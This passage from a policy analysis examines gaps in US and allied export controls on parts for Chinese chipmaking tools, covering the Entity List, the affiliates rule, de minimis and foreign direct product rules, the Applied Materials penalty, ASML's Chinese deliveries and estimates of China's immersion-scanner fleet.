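Putting a toolmaker on the Entity List closes the EAR99 gap for that company, because its American suppliers then need a licence even for the pumps and fasteners that the toolmaking clause leaves out. The requirement applies whether or not the supplier knows what the part is for, so a pump for the factory's heating system needs a licence just as a pump for a scanner does.

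SMEE has been in this position since December 2022. The largest expansion of the list came in December 2024, when the US government added 140 organisations, most of them toolmakers. They included Naura and Piotech, two of China's leading makers of equipment for etching and depositing films, and SiCarrier, a younger company with a wide range of planned tools. In his testimony at the House hearing, McGuire says the list covers "the vast majority" of Chinese toolmakers.

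He does not think it covers all of them, since he asks the Commerce Department to make sure that every toolmaker and every affiliate is on the list. But he names no missing toolmaker. His appendix of companies that were still unlisted in November 2025 consists mainly of chip factories and their affiliates:

- Huawei's affiliated fabs, such as Jing Peng Hi-Tech, Dongguan Guangmao and Wuhan CXT
- newer SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin
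- the memory maker CXMT, and companies linked to its rival YMTC
- the chipmaker Huali, which McGuire says is developing a 7 nm process
- GTX Semiconductor, which he calls a "cut out" for ICRD, an organisation already on the list

These companies matter for parts controls because a fab can buy spares for its own machines or pass parts on to a toolmaker. An unlisted fab that makes advanced chips still falls under the American end-use rule if the supplier knows what it makes. But SMIC, for instance, describes its unlisted sites as 28 nm plants, while McGuire cites evidence that they are working on finer processes. A supplier that accepts the public description can treat an EAR99 shipment as an ordinary sale.

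Listed companies do not all face the same restrictions either. McGuire points out that several SMIC subsidiaries, and the YMTC subsidiary XMC, are listed under more lenient licensing policies than their parents, so they can still receive equipment.

The government also takes time to restrict a company after it becomes a problem. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 congressional report on chip-tool sales to China, describes substitute companies that received American equipment when restricted Chinese companies could not. The government did not restrict some of these substitutes until perhaps December 2024. A toolmaker could also buy parts through substitutes, and more easily, because a crate of encoders attracts less attention than a machine weighing many tonnes.

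### The 50 percent affiliates rule

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions on a company did not automatically apply to its subsidiaries. Exporters could not supply a listed parent through an unlisted subsidiary, but a subsidiary that was the real buyer and user counted as a separate company.

BIS changed this with the affiliates rule, published on September 30, 2025. The rule gave a company the same licence requirement as its owners if one or more listed companies held at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies. Chinese groups could no longer escape the list by setting up a new subsidiary. Exporters also had to research who owned their customers instead of looking up a name.

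It lasted about six weeks before its suspension began on November 10, 2025. The Star's *‘Close the loopholes’* (2025) reports that the Trump administration agreed to pause it for a year in exchange for looser Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports. At the House hearing ten days into the pause, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected that it gave Chinese companies a year to create workarounds.

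The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues it through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the US-China trade truce. As of early December 2026, the rule remains in the regulations but has no effect, and it will take effect again in January unless BIS postpones it again.

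Restoring the ownership test would help with ordinary subsidiaries but not with every company on McGuire's list. The test would not cover a front company whose shares belong to someone else, or one in which listed companies hold 49 percent. Several of McGuire's examples have looser ties to listed companies, such as a shared purpose or a location across the street from a listed fab. Officials would still have to identify and name these companies one at a time.

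### Five parts and three buyers

Suppose an American exporter has orders for five parts from three Chinese buyers. The first buyer is a toolmaker on the Entity List. The second is an unlisted subsidiary, 60 percent owned by the toolmaker, that builds modules for the toolmaker's scanners and will use the parts itself. The third is an ordinary manufacturer of packaging machines. The exporter knows all of these facts.

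The classifications are assumptions, because a real laser, encoder or pump could fall under a different entry, depending on its specifications. The lens is for an immersion scanner with an overlay of 1.4 nm, which puts it in 3B001. The laser is for an older scanner and belongs in 3B991. The encoder, a catalogue model that machine-tool makers also use, is EAR99, as are the pump and the fastener. The example also assumes that China cannot make adequate versions of the lens, laser and encoder, that few countries supply them, and that "all parts" means every part of a kind that goes into a chipmaking machine.

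For each rule, the table lists the buyers for which the exporter would need a licence if that rule were the only one in force. The last column gives the combined result of existing US law, with the affiliates rule suspended.

| Part | Listed parts only | Listed parts for toolmaking | Every item to a named buyer | Chokepoint parts countrywide | All parts countrywide | US law, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
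| Laser light source (3B991) | none | toolmaker, affiliate | toolmaker | all three | all three | toolmaker, affiliate |
| Projection lens (3B001) | all three | toolmaker, affiliate | toolmaker | all three | all three | all three |
| Position encoder (EAR99) | none | none | toolmaker | all three | all three | toolmaker |
| Vacuum pump (EAR99) | none | none | toolmaker | none | all three | toolmaker |
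| Standard fastener (EAR99) | none | none | toolmaker | none | all three | toolmaker |

If the affiliates rule came back into force, the last column would list the affiliate alongside the toolmaker for the encoder, pump and fastener. The results for the laser and lens would not change, because US law already requires a licence to supply those parts to the affiliate.

A chokepoint rule would add nothing to American law on the lens, and would extend the law on the laser only to sales to ordinary manufacturers, which have no obvious use for a lithography laser. That could still be worthwhile, since a front company would probably claim to be an ordinary manufacturer, but an exporter should find such an order suspicious even without the rule.

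The choice of rule matters most for the encoder, which is valuable to a scanner maker and hard for China to replace, but is not on any list because it also has ordinary uses. US law bars the toolmaker from buying it but allows the subsidiary next door to do so. How much a chokepoint rule would improve on American controls therefore depends on how many important subcomponents resemble the encoder rather than the lens.

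The buyer in the example also told the truth. If the affiliate claimed to make packaging machines, and the exporter had no reason to doubt it, the exporter would not apply for a licence for the laser. The best argument for the countrywide rules is that they do not depend on the buyer's honesty. The results for the pump and the fastener are less persuasive, because requiring a licence to sell them to the packaging-machine maker would do very little to slow the development of a Chinese scanner.

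### What the witnesses asked for

None of the three witnesses at the November 20, 2025 hearing called for requiring a licence for every chipmaking machine part sold to anyone in China. All three considered allied cooperation important, but they differed on how much weight to give it and how soon Washington should act alone.

McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the broadest and most detailed proposal. For machines, he wants countrywide controls on all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers, the size every advanced fab uses. He also wants them on the tools in entries 3B993 and 3B994, which the US government has already identified as chokepoints. The headings of those entries include specially designed components, so the countrywide controls would presumably cover those parts too.

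For other parts, his proposal targets specific buyers. The government would put every Chinese toolmaker and affiliate on the Entity List, then apply a stricter version of the listing that also blocks components from allied countries. The restrictions on those companies would be very broad, but any buyer not on the list could still purchase an EAR99 encoder.

That is a little odd, because McGuire himself says that lists of buyers cannot keep up with the pace of Chinese construction and the complexity of Chinese corporate structures. He prefers countrywide controls on machines because they leave fewer opportunities for diversion inside China. The same reasoning applies to parts, which are smaller and easier to divert. But a buyer list makes sense for parts if most of them have ordinary uses, unlike a 300 mm etching machine, which few people outside the chip industry need.

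Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, agreed that components were a gap but did not say which ones governments should cover. In his written testimony, *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) warned that uncontrolled components allow Chinese companies to rebuild advanced equipment. He said American and allied companies may even sell China some subcomponents of EUV machines. The exceptions in the "specially designed" test could allow such sales.

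Ball was more concerned with method than with breadth. He would try diplomacy first and, if talks failed "in the near term", turn to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to some foreign-made goods. McGuire would apply that rule to the allies immediately and exempt each country once its controls matched the American ones. Ball also spent more time on the cost to American companies, which he said were losing sales in China to foreign competitors while the controls achieved little.

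Kevin Wolf was the most cautious of the three. He ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, when BIS introduced the present definition of "specially designed", and is now a partner at the law firm Akin Gump. According to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary of the hearing, *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), Wolf asked policymakers to define loopholes precisely and to avoid measures that harm American industry too much. In that summary, he argued that governments should control an item if national security requires it and otherwise leave it alone.

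In earlier testimony to the Senate, however, Wolf (2023) called for standards that would give allied governments the legal power to control unlisted items for end uses and end users of concern. Such a power could cover an EAR99 encoder for a Chinese toolmaker. He seems to object less to controlling unlisted parts than to doing so without a clear purpose or without the allies.

Wolf also doubted whether the government could enforce its existing controls. According to The Star, he testified that only two American officers deal specifically with export controls on China. Medill on the Hill's *House Committee Warns Export Control Loopholes Are Accelerating China's Chipmaking* (2025) reports that he attributed BIS's staffing gaps to layoffs and restructuring across the government, and asked for more subject experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. McGuire also wanted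 more money and technical staff for BIS, but his proposals would increase the load on its current staff, at least until the new people arrived.

### Would a rule on every part work?

A rule on all parts would end arguments about what is specially designed, and a front company would gain nothing by staying off the Entity List. Even ordinary parts matter, because a toolmaker needs all of its parts and has to test any replacement before relying on it.

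But an EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, according to McGuire, and many are things like screws and cables that any industrial country makes. If each of ASML's roughly 5,100 suppliers applied for one licence a month, BIS would receive about 61,000 applications a year.

Exporters could complete the applications easily. BIS estimates that each one takes 29.7 minutes, so 61,000 would take about 30,000 hours, or roughly fifteen people working full-time for a year, which is trivial for an industry of this size. Reviewing them would be much harder, because an official has to work out who the buyer is and whether its explanation is believable. A government could issue general licences for harmless parts, but it would then need a list again, this time of parts that do not need control.

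Backfilling is also easiest for ordinary parts. A Chinese toolmaker that could not buy American parts would get its fasteners in China and could try Japan or Germany for pumps. Sales of whole machines suggest that foreign companies take these opportunities. According to figures McGuire cites, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese buyers that American firms could not supply between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent.

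Reinsch (2024) similarly argues in CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American controls on chipmaking equipment push China to develop its own tools and buy more from third countries, which eventually weakens American technological leadership. Beijing was funding its own toolmakers long before these controls, so it is hard to say how much of their growth the controls caused. But the argument is strongest for ordinary parts, where a ban deprives American suppliers of sales and delays the Chinese toolmaker by perhaps a few months of testing.

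Much of the harm from a countrywide rule would fall on companies that have nothing to do with chips, because makers of pumps, sensors and fasteners would need a licence to sell to any Chinese customer. Even if BIS approved every application, those customers would have good reason to switch to suppliers in other countries, because it is risky to rely on a supplier that might have to wait months for permission. Beijing could also retaliate. Kamlager-Dove warned at the hearing that other countries might see new restrictions as a restart of the trade war rather than a security measure, and China has already used its rare earth exports to win the suspension of the affiliates rule.

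A narrower rule seems likely to provide most of the benefit of a rule on every part, with much less burden. BIS could change the toolmaking clause of section 744.23 to cover any item under US jurisdiction, as the clause on advanced fabs already does, perhaps with an exception for simple parts such as fasteners. The unlisted affiliate in the example would then need a licence for the encoder and the pump, while the packaging-machine maker could keep buying both. A buyer could still lie about what it was making, so the change would work best with a countrywide control on the few unlisted parts that China cannot replace. Even then, the controls would bind only sellers of items under US jurisdiction, and many of the best encoders and pumps come from Japan and Europe.

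## Re-exported parts and parts from allied suppliers

An American part stays under American export law wherever it goes. If a distributor in Singapore wants to sell a US-made encoder to SMEE, the Chinese scanner maker on the Entity List, it needs a licence from Washington, just as the manufacturer would. A Japanese company that sells SMEE an encoder it makes itself usually needs no American licence. The two sales call for different remedies, though people often describe both as leaks through third countries. The distributor breaks the law if it ships without a licence, so better enforcement could stop it. The Japanese company's sale is legal, so stopping it would require Japan or the United States to change its rules.

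### Four kinds of sale

Re-export is the shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, as in the distributor's case. If a crate leaves the United States for Shanghai and changes ships in Singapore, US rules treat it as an export to China, not a re-export, so it needs the same licence as a direct shipment.

A foreign subsidiary also re-exports when it ships American goods from one foreign country to another. But if it makes its own product abroad, American ownership does not by itself bring that product under the export regulations. According to McGuire, subsidiaries of American and allied firms sold equipment to Entity-Listed Chinese fabs that their parent companies could not supply. He says the Biden administration extended its controls in December 2024 because it had learned of these sales.

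An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within one foreign country. If an unlisted Chinese packaging firm buys an American encoder and resells it to SMEE, the resale needs a US licence even though the encoder stays in China. In one example, BIS doesn't count moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the fab that the exporter originally named as its user, because neither the user nor the use changes.

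In backfilling, a foreign supplier sells its own product to a customer that American firms can no longer supply, so nobody re-exports anything or breaks a law. To stop it, the US government has to persuade the supplier's government to act or extend American law to the foreign product. It can extend the law based on either what the product contains or how it was made.

### Counting American content

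The de minimis rule covers foreign-made products that contain American parts. "De minimis" is a legal term for an amount too small to matter, which the rule sets as a share of the product's value. For most goods going to China, the threshold is 25 percent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*. For a few heavily sanctioned countries, it is 10 percent.

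A foreign manufacturer makes the calculation in four steps:

1. It identifies the American parts in its product.
2. It keeps only the controlled ones, meaning those that would need a US licence if someone shipped them separately to the country where the product is going.
3. It adds up their fair market value and divides the total by the value of the finished product.
4. It compares the result with the threshold. At or below 25 percent, the product is outside US export law on this ground.

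The regulation, which the customs reference site CustomsMobile reprints, gives the third step as a formula:

controlled US share = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of finished product × 100

Suppose a European company sells an immersion scanner to a Chinese fab for $60 million, including $18 million of American parts. Of those parts, $6 million worth would need a licence for China. The other $12 million worth are EAR99 parts and parts in entries like 3B991, which do not normally need one. The controlled share is 6 ÷ 60, or 10 percent, so the machine is outside US law even though 30 percent of its value is American.

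| Controlled US parts in the $60 million scanner | Controlled share | Under US law at the 25 percent threshold? | Under US law at the zero threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | no | no |
| $6 million | 10% | no | yes |
| $15 million | 25% | no | yes |
| $18 million | 30% | yes | yes |

The American parts are worth $18 million in every row, and the rows differ only in how many of those parts the US government controls for China. If the government began to require a licence for another $10 million of them, the controlled share would rise to about 27 percent and the whole scanner would come under US law. When it leaves a part off its list, it therefore gives up some influence over foreign machines as well as control over the part. But a longer list also gives the European company a reason to buy its parts elsewhere.

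The last column applies to certain lithography machines, for which BIS has abolished the minimum. The zero threshold covers the immersion scanners in entry 3B993 if they are going to a fab for the development or production of advanced logic chips. A single controlled sensor worth $5,000 would bring such a scanner under US law. But the machine must contain at least one controlled part, so even a zero threshold depends on which parts are on the control list.

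BIS relied less on licence requirements for individual parts when it added two more zero thresholds in December 2024. These apply to various kinds of chipmaking equipment that contain an American chip. As the rule is worded, the chip only has to appear on the control list under electronics, computers, or telecommunications and information security, and need not itself require a licence for China.

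### ASML's 1970i and 1980i

The zero threshold for 3B993 scanners does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan had listed its immersion scanners in July 2023, so the rule mainly affected two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. From late 2023 ASML needed American licences to ship them to advanced Chinese fabs, although it builds them in the Netherlands. The Dutch government used the exception in 2024.

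In September 2024 the Dutch government put both models on its national list. ASML announced it would now apply for export licenses to the Dutch government instead of the US government, and cited the paragraph of the US regulations that contains the exception. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* quotes ASML calling the move a "technical change" with no expected effect on its financial outlook. An analysis in Domino Theory attributes the earlier US jurisdiction to the foreign direct product rule, but the paragraph ASML cited is part of the de minimis rule.

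The Dutch requirement is broader in one way, because it applies to exports to any buyer outside the EU, whatever chips the buyer makes. But the American exception depends only on whether the exporting country lists the machine, not on how that country decides licence applications. Washington therefore gave up its say over these sales in exchange for a Dutch licence requirement, without a guarantee that the Dutch would refuse the same customers.

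### Products of American technology

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can bring a foreign product under US law if American technology, software or equipment was used to make it, regardless of the value of its American parts. BIS has several versions of the rule, and the two most relevant here date from December 2024. One covers the most advanced tools bound for any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of equipment bound for organisations, mainly advanced fabs, that BIS has marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

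A foreign supplier has to work through four questions:

1. Is the product in an entry that the rule covers? The countrywide version covers the most advanced tools in 3B001 and 3B002, including scanners. The Footnote 5 version covers most of the other chipmaking entries, among them 3B991, 3B993 and 3B994, along with specially designed parts where an entry includes them.
2. Did American technology contribute? It did if the product comes directly from certain US technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment does. It also did if the product contains something from such a plant, such as a chip.
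3. Does the supplier know, or have reason to know, where the product is going? For the countrywide version, the destination has to be China or another country under a US arms embargo. For the other, a Footnote 5 organisation has to be a party to the deal, or the product has to be going into equipment that such an organisation makes, buys or orders.
4. Does an exemption apply?

For a scanner, the answer to the second question is almost always yes. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it tells suppliers to treat even one chip in a product as a warning that the rule applies. McGuire argues that a toolmaker could avoid the rule only by removing American technology from the entire semiconductor supply chain.

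The Footnote 5 rule, however, excludes many parts. BIS states that the rule does not apply to a foreign product outside the entries it names. If none of those entries describes a Japanese encoder, the rule does not restrict its sale, even to a Footnote 5 fab. This holds even if the encoder is full of chips made in factories that use American equipment.

This is a problem for McGuire's plan to cut Chinese toolmakers off from allied components, which relies on the Footnote 5 rule. Without the exemption for allies, the rule would block a Japanese laser that fits 3B991, but it would block the encoder only if BIS also expanded the range of products the rule covers.

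### The exemption for 33 countries

These distinctions don't affect most allied suppliers, because BIS exempted 33 countries, including Germany, from most of the new requirements. BIS explained that these countries' governments belong to the multilateral export control arrangements and have the authority to control the important equipment themselves. McGuire describes the exemption as a choice by the Biden administration, which was still urging the allies to match the American rules.

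Whether a supplier needs an American licence depends partly on where it has its headquarters. Under the countrywide rule, a supplier that ships from an exempt country needs no licence unless it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Under the Footnote 5 rule, the requirements can also differ between American and allied companies that ship from elsewhere. Suppose an American and a Japanese toolmaker each have a factory in a country outside the US government's group of close export control partners. Only the American company's factory needs a licence to send a 3B991 tool to a Footnote 5 fab, but both factories need one to send a 3B993 tool.

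The rule therefore closed much of the subsidiary loophole for American companies but left part of it open for their allied competitors. The rule is stricter inside China, where, despite the exemption, the Chinese branch of a Dutch or Japanese company needs an American licence to transfer a 3B993 item to a Footnote 5 organisation.

The exemption does not cover American goods or foreign machines with more than 25 percent controlled American content. A Japanese trader that resells an American laser to SMEE is re-exporting it and still needs a licence. The exemption matters most for products that allied companies develop and make themselves, such as the Japanese encoder. The law of the supplier's own country usually governs these products.

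### What the allies control themselves

According to McGuire, the allies' rules on parts cover only components specially designed for machines under countrywide control. He considers this a significant loophole because Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems for chipmaking tools.

The Dutch government has confirmed most of this for the Netherlands. In written answers to the television news programme Nieuwsuur (2025), the foreign ministry said that exporters are in principle free to send unlisted goods to China, even to a defence company. It acknowledged that the controls don't cover some parts that a scanner can't work without. It explained that some of these parts are less advanced and easy to buy worldwide, so a Dutch control would not be effective.

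Vacuum pumps are available from other suppliers, which is a good reason not to control them. That reason is much weaker for a part that only two or three allied countries supply, since each could use the others' sales to excuse its own.

EU law has an end-use control for unlisted goods with a military use, but it applies only to countries under an arms embargo. The ministry explained that the control does not cover China, even though the EU has had an arms embargo on the country since 1989. That embargo is a political declaration, and the EU's dual-use regulation recognises only embargoes in certain formal decisions, such as those of the Council or the UN Security Council. A Dutch exporter that suspects a Chinese buyer will put unlisted goods to military use therefore has no duty to report it, though the ministry says companies often do. Exporters must report a suspected link to weapons of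 mass destruction or the means of delivering them.

The government can still require a licence for a particular transaction. It would not tell Nieuwsuur how often it had done so, which makes it hard to judge how much this power limits the trade.

The same regulation applies in Germany, where ASML's optics supplier Zeiss is based, so the ministry's reasoning about the embargo should hold for German suppliers too. German authorities can add items to their own national list. They can also require a licence for an item on another member state's list if they notify the exporter of a security concern. Such a notice could stop a particular shipment of lenses, but it is not a general control on parts for Chinese toolmakers.

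Japan's end-use controls on unlisted goods concern weapons, so they do not obviously apply to a laser or an encoder for a commercial scanner. None of the three allies has an equivalent of the American end-use control on parts used to build chipmaking machines.

McGuire's claim is therefore broadly right for unlisted parts, and for parts of a Chinese scanner that does not meet the allies' own technical limits. But selling a Chinese toolmaker parts specially designed for ASML's restricted scanners still requires a licence. The allies could close much of the gap with an end-use control of their own, but the Dutch government, at least, is reluctant to add restrictions under American pressure. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated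 to" over an American bill on ASML's sales.

### Applied Materials and SMIC

The best-documented re-export case in chipmaking equipment concerns ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials admitted 56 violations and agreed to pay $252.5 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

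Until September 2020, Applied Materials built this equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to SMIC. Most of what it sold to SMIC was classified as 3B991 or EAR99 and needed no licence. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions on some customers, the company had begun planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would partly build the equipment and send it to a subsidiary in South Korea with the remaining parts. The subsidiary would finish assembling and testing the equipment, then ship it to SMIC.

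On September 25, 2020, BIS notified Applied Materials that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain items, including those in 3B991. A manager wrote the next day that the company had to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. In December SMIC went on the Entity List, and from then on every item under US jurisdiction needed a licence. Applied Materials applied for licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but used the Korean route while it waited. Between March 2021 and June 2022 it sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters that way. The charges also cover two attempted shipments, and the goods were worth about $126 million in all.

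The company's trade compliance staff believed that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. That concept comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations. BIS concluded that the equipment was still American because production had begun in the United States and virtually all the parts came from there. The de minimis rule did not apply because it covers only foreign-made items that incorporate American content, and BIS found that no foreign-made item had been created in Korea.

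The implanters also had an outer enclosure and a wafer-loading unit, which Applied Materials had made in Asia and shipped to SMIC from Singapore. BIS did not object to these parts, which were foreign-made and fell under neither the de minimis rule nor the FDPR. SMIC was therefore receiving some parts of a machine legally from Singapore and the rest illegally from another Asian country.

The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which BIS describes as the legal maximum. Applied Materials must also carry out two audits of its exports to China, and BIS can ban it from exporting if it doesn't pay the penalty or complete the audits. Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters that the company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their related investigations.

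The internal messages that BIS quotes also show that Applied Materials feared backfilling. In January 2021 a manager wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door" with offers of immediate delivery. Applied Materials expected to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, probably permanently. This suggests that a unilateral American control gives the exporter it restricts a strong reason to look for a permissive reading of the rules, though that reason does not excuse the violations.

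### ASML and the military institute

In December 2025 Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had supplied five Chinese customers with links to the defence industry in 2024. One was the 24th Research Institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group. According to Nieuwsuur, the institute received a part for adjusting a chipmaking machine. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* says the institute's brochures describe it as the home of China's only national laboratory for military chips. The other customers included SiEn and a SMIC subsidiary, both on US sanctions lists.

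No government has accused ASML of breaking the law over these deliveries. The company told Nieuwsuur (2025) that the list contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. The foreign ministry would not discuss individual companies but confirmed that goods not on the control list face no export restrictions.

The report also says that ASML delivered a DUV machine to the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy in February 2024. Nieuwsuur put it to the ministry that there must have been a licence because DUV machines are under export control, but the Dutch list has never covered dry scanners, and in February 2024 it did not yet cover the 1970i and 1980i either. Nieuwsuur could not establish which model the academy had received.

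In *ASML deserved better*, Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the Leiden Asia Centre, criticised the report for leaving out which parts ASML had delivered and for which systems. She also objected that the report relied on four anonymous experts for the claim that the parts were crucial. This is a fair objection to any conclusion about how much the deliveries helped the Chinese military. But the legal point doesn't depend on those experts, because the ministry itself says a part can be necessary to a scanner and still need no licence.

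A more serious allegation followed in June 2026. According to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders that one of the company's most advanced machines might have reached China. His team believed it had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and transport equipment there, but repeatedly declined to show it. ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). An internal Dutch government memo from July calls the Bloomberg story "rumours" (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen*, 2026). This can't count as a documented case of diversion unless the US government produces its evidence.

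### What officials can see

Applied Materials was unusually easy to investigate because it was American, kept detailed records, and had applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC alone. Even so, BIS did not impose the penalty until three and a half years after the last attempted shipment. A small foreign trading company that resells encoders would leave far less evidence, and BIS would have less power to make it hand that evidence over.

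Officials learn about a buyer before goods leave the country mainly through licence applications. An exporter applying for an individual Dutch licence must name the product, its value, the end user and the intended use. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China, including Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, in the five years to October 2025. It does not publish refusals.

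In October 2025, 41 companies also held "global" licences, which cover several deliveries. Some of these licences name no end users, so the exporter must do part of the checking, though military customers are excluded. Dutch customs officers choose which shipments to inspect based on risk, and the government audits holders of global licences afterwards.

If a part needs no licence, the government usually receives none of this information. In the Dutch case, it is unclear whether anyone else is responsible for assessing the buyer. ASML told Nieuwsuur that suppliers cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should face export controls, because national security is a matter for governments. When asked about companies' responsibility for their customers, the ministry replied only that companies have to comply with export control and sanctions law.

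American suppliers have a heavier duty, since they can break the law even if they only had reason to know about a forbidden use. In December 2024 BIS added eight warning signs that they must resolve before going ahead. One is an order for equipment that suppliers normally install themselves, placed by a distributor that has no factory. Another is a new customer that wants a product designed for a company now on the Entity List. These warnings should work reasonably well for custom-built subsystems, but they help little with a catalogue encoder that thousands of ordinary customers buy.

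Once goods are in China, American officials have to rely mainly on inspections called end-use checks, which they can't carry out without the Chinese government's cooperation. Since October 2022 BIS has had a policy of restricting companies if their government prevents a check for too long, which gives Beijing some reason to cooperate. But Wolf, as reported by The Star, put the number of American officers for export controls on China at two. That figure probably refers to officers posted abroad, because many more people work on China licences in Washington. Two people could visit only a tiny fraction of the factories that buy American parts.

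Inspectors also learn more from a visit when they are looking for a machine than when they are looking for a part. A scanner is difficult to move, so one found in the right building will probably stay there. An encoder could be inside any of hundreds of machines, or in a drawer, and an inspector who finds it can't tell where it will be next month.

Most ideas for better monitoring are more practical for whole machines than for small parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends that toolmakers sell only to final users, notify BIS of their exports and fit their equipment with location tracking. BIS already requires something similar under a special exemption for certain restricted Chinese fabs that do not make advanced chips. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment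 for advanced chips. This is a reasonable burden for a machine that costs tens of millions of dollars, but few suppliers could do the same for every encoder and pump. Officials have their best chance to control small parts before the sale, when they can still require the supplier to identify the buyer and the part's intended use.

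## Spare parts and servicing for machines already in China

Even if ASML stopped selling scanners to China, Chinese fabs would still have several hundred immersion machines, which need parts and skilled engineers to stay accurate. Some advocates of export controls consider restrictions on spare parts and servicing just as important as a ban on new machines, because such restrictions could reduce China's existing capacity, while a ban only limits how much it can add.

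### How many machines China has

In November 2023, ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said the company would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China by the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). The number of scanners must be lower, because metrology machines only measure wafers. ASML's target of 600 DUV machines a year was for production worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) explains in a correction. Some reports at the time mistranslated it as a plan to install 600 machines in China.

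The total has grown since then. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China took 70 percent of the immersion scanners and 64 percent of the dry ones that ASML sold in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion and 245 dry machines that year, so about 90 and 157 of them, respectively, went to China. If Shen's figure was right, China had more than 1,600 ASML machines by the end of 2024, including metrology equipment.

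For immersion scanners alone, the most detailed count is in 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. It cites an unnamed report that Chinese fabs had acquired about 343 by early 2026:

| Model | Machines | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1970i and older | about 45 | 13% |
| NXT:1980i | about 270 | 79% |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | 6% |
| NXT:2100i | 6 | 2% |

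This estimate covers cumulative imports, so it may include machines that are no longer running. It does not list the NXT:2000i separately, though Chinese firms also bought that model.

Other figures support only part of the total of 343. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024. These must be immersion machines, because China bought more than 180 scanners of all types in 2024 alone. The number also fits annual immersion imports of 15–20 in each of the first two years, nearly 60 in 2023 and about 90 in 2024. The other 160 or so would have to date from before 2021 or after 2024. This is possible, since ASML introduced the 1980i in 2015, but "about 300, give or take 50" is probably a safer estimate of the fleet than 343.

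### What the 2024 purchases could print

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion machines China bought in 2024 could support "several million" 7 nm-class wafers a year. It starts with a machine that exposes 275 wafers an hour and never stops:

275 wafers × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 2.4 million passes a year

Ninety machines could make about 217 million passes a year, where a pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. The report doesn't state how many passes it assumes for each finished wafer, but it gives roughly 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip. Dividing the passes by 80 gives about 2.7 million wafers a year.

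That is a theoretical maximum, and the real figure is lower for several reasons. The 80 steps may count each of the dozen or so critical layers only once. An immersion machine needs two to four exposures for each of those layers, which would raise the total to between 92 and 116. Scanners also stop for maintenance, adjustments and test wafers. The table assumes that they print for 70 percent of the year and that half the chips work. Both figures are illustrative because SMIC does not publish its own.

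| Assumption added at each step | Annual output of 90 machines |
|---|---|
| 275 wafers an hour, without a break | 217 million passes |
| 80 passes per wafer | 2.7 million wafers (theoretical ceiling) |
| 116 passes per wafer | 1.9 million wafers |
| 70 percent uptime | 1.3 million wafers |
| half of the chips work | the good chips of 0.65 million flawless wafers |

The real figure could be higher, because the same machines can run at up to 330 wafers an hour and a fab can print the coarser layers on dry scanners. But the calculation assumes that all 90 machines print 7 nm logic chips, while many of them make memory or 28 nm chips.

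Even the lowest result is far more than Huawei needs for AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute gives Huawei's 2026 target as 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its processors. If a wafer holds 60 of these dies and half of them work, Huawei would need about 53,000 wafers, which four machines could print under the assumptions in the table. If only a fifth of the dies worked, Huawei would need nine or ten machines.

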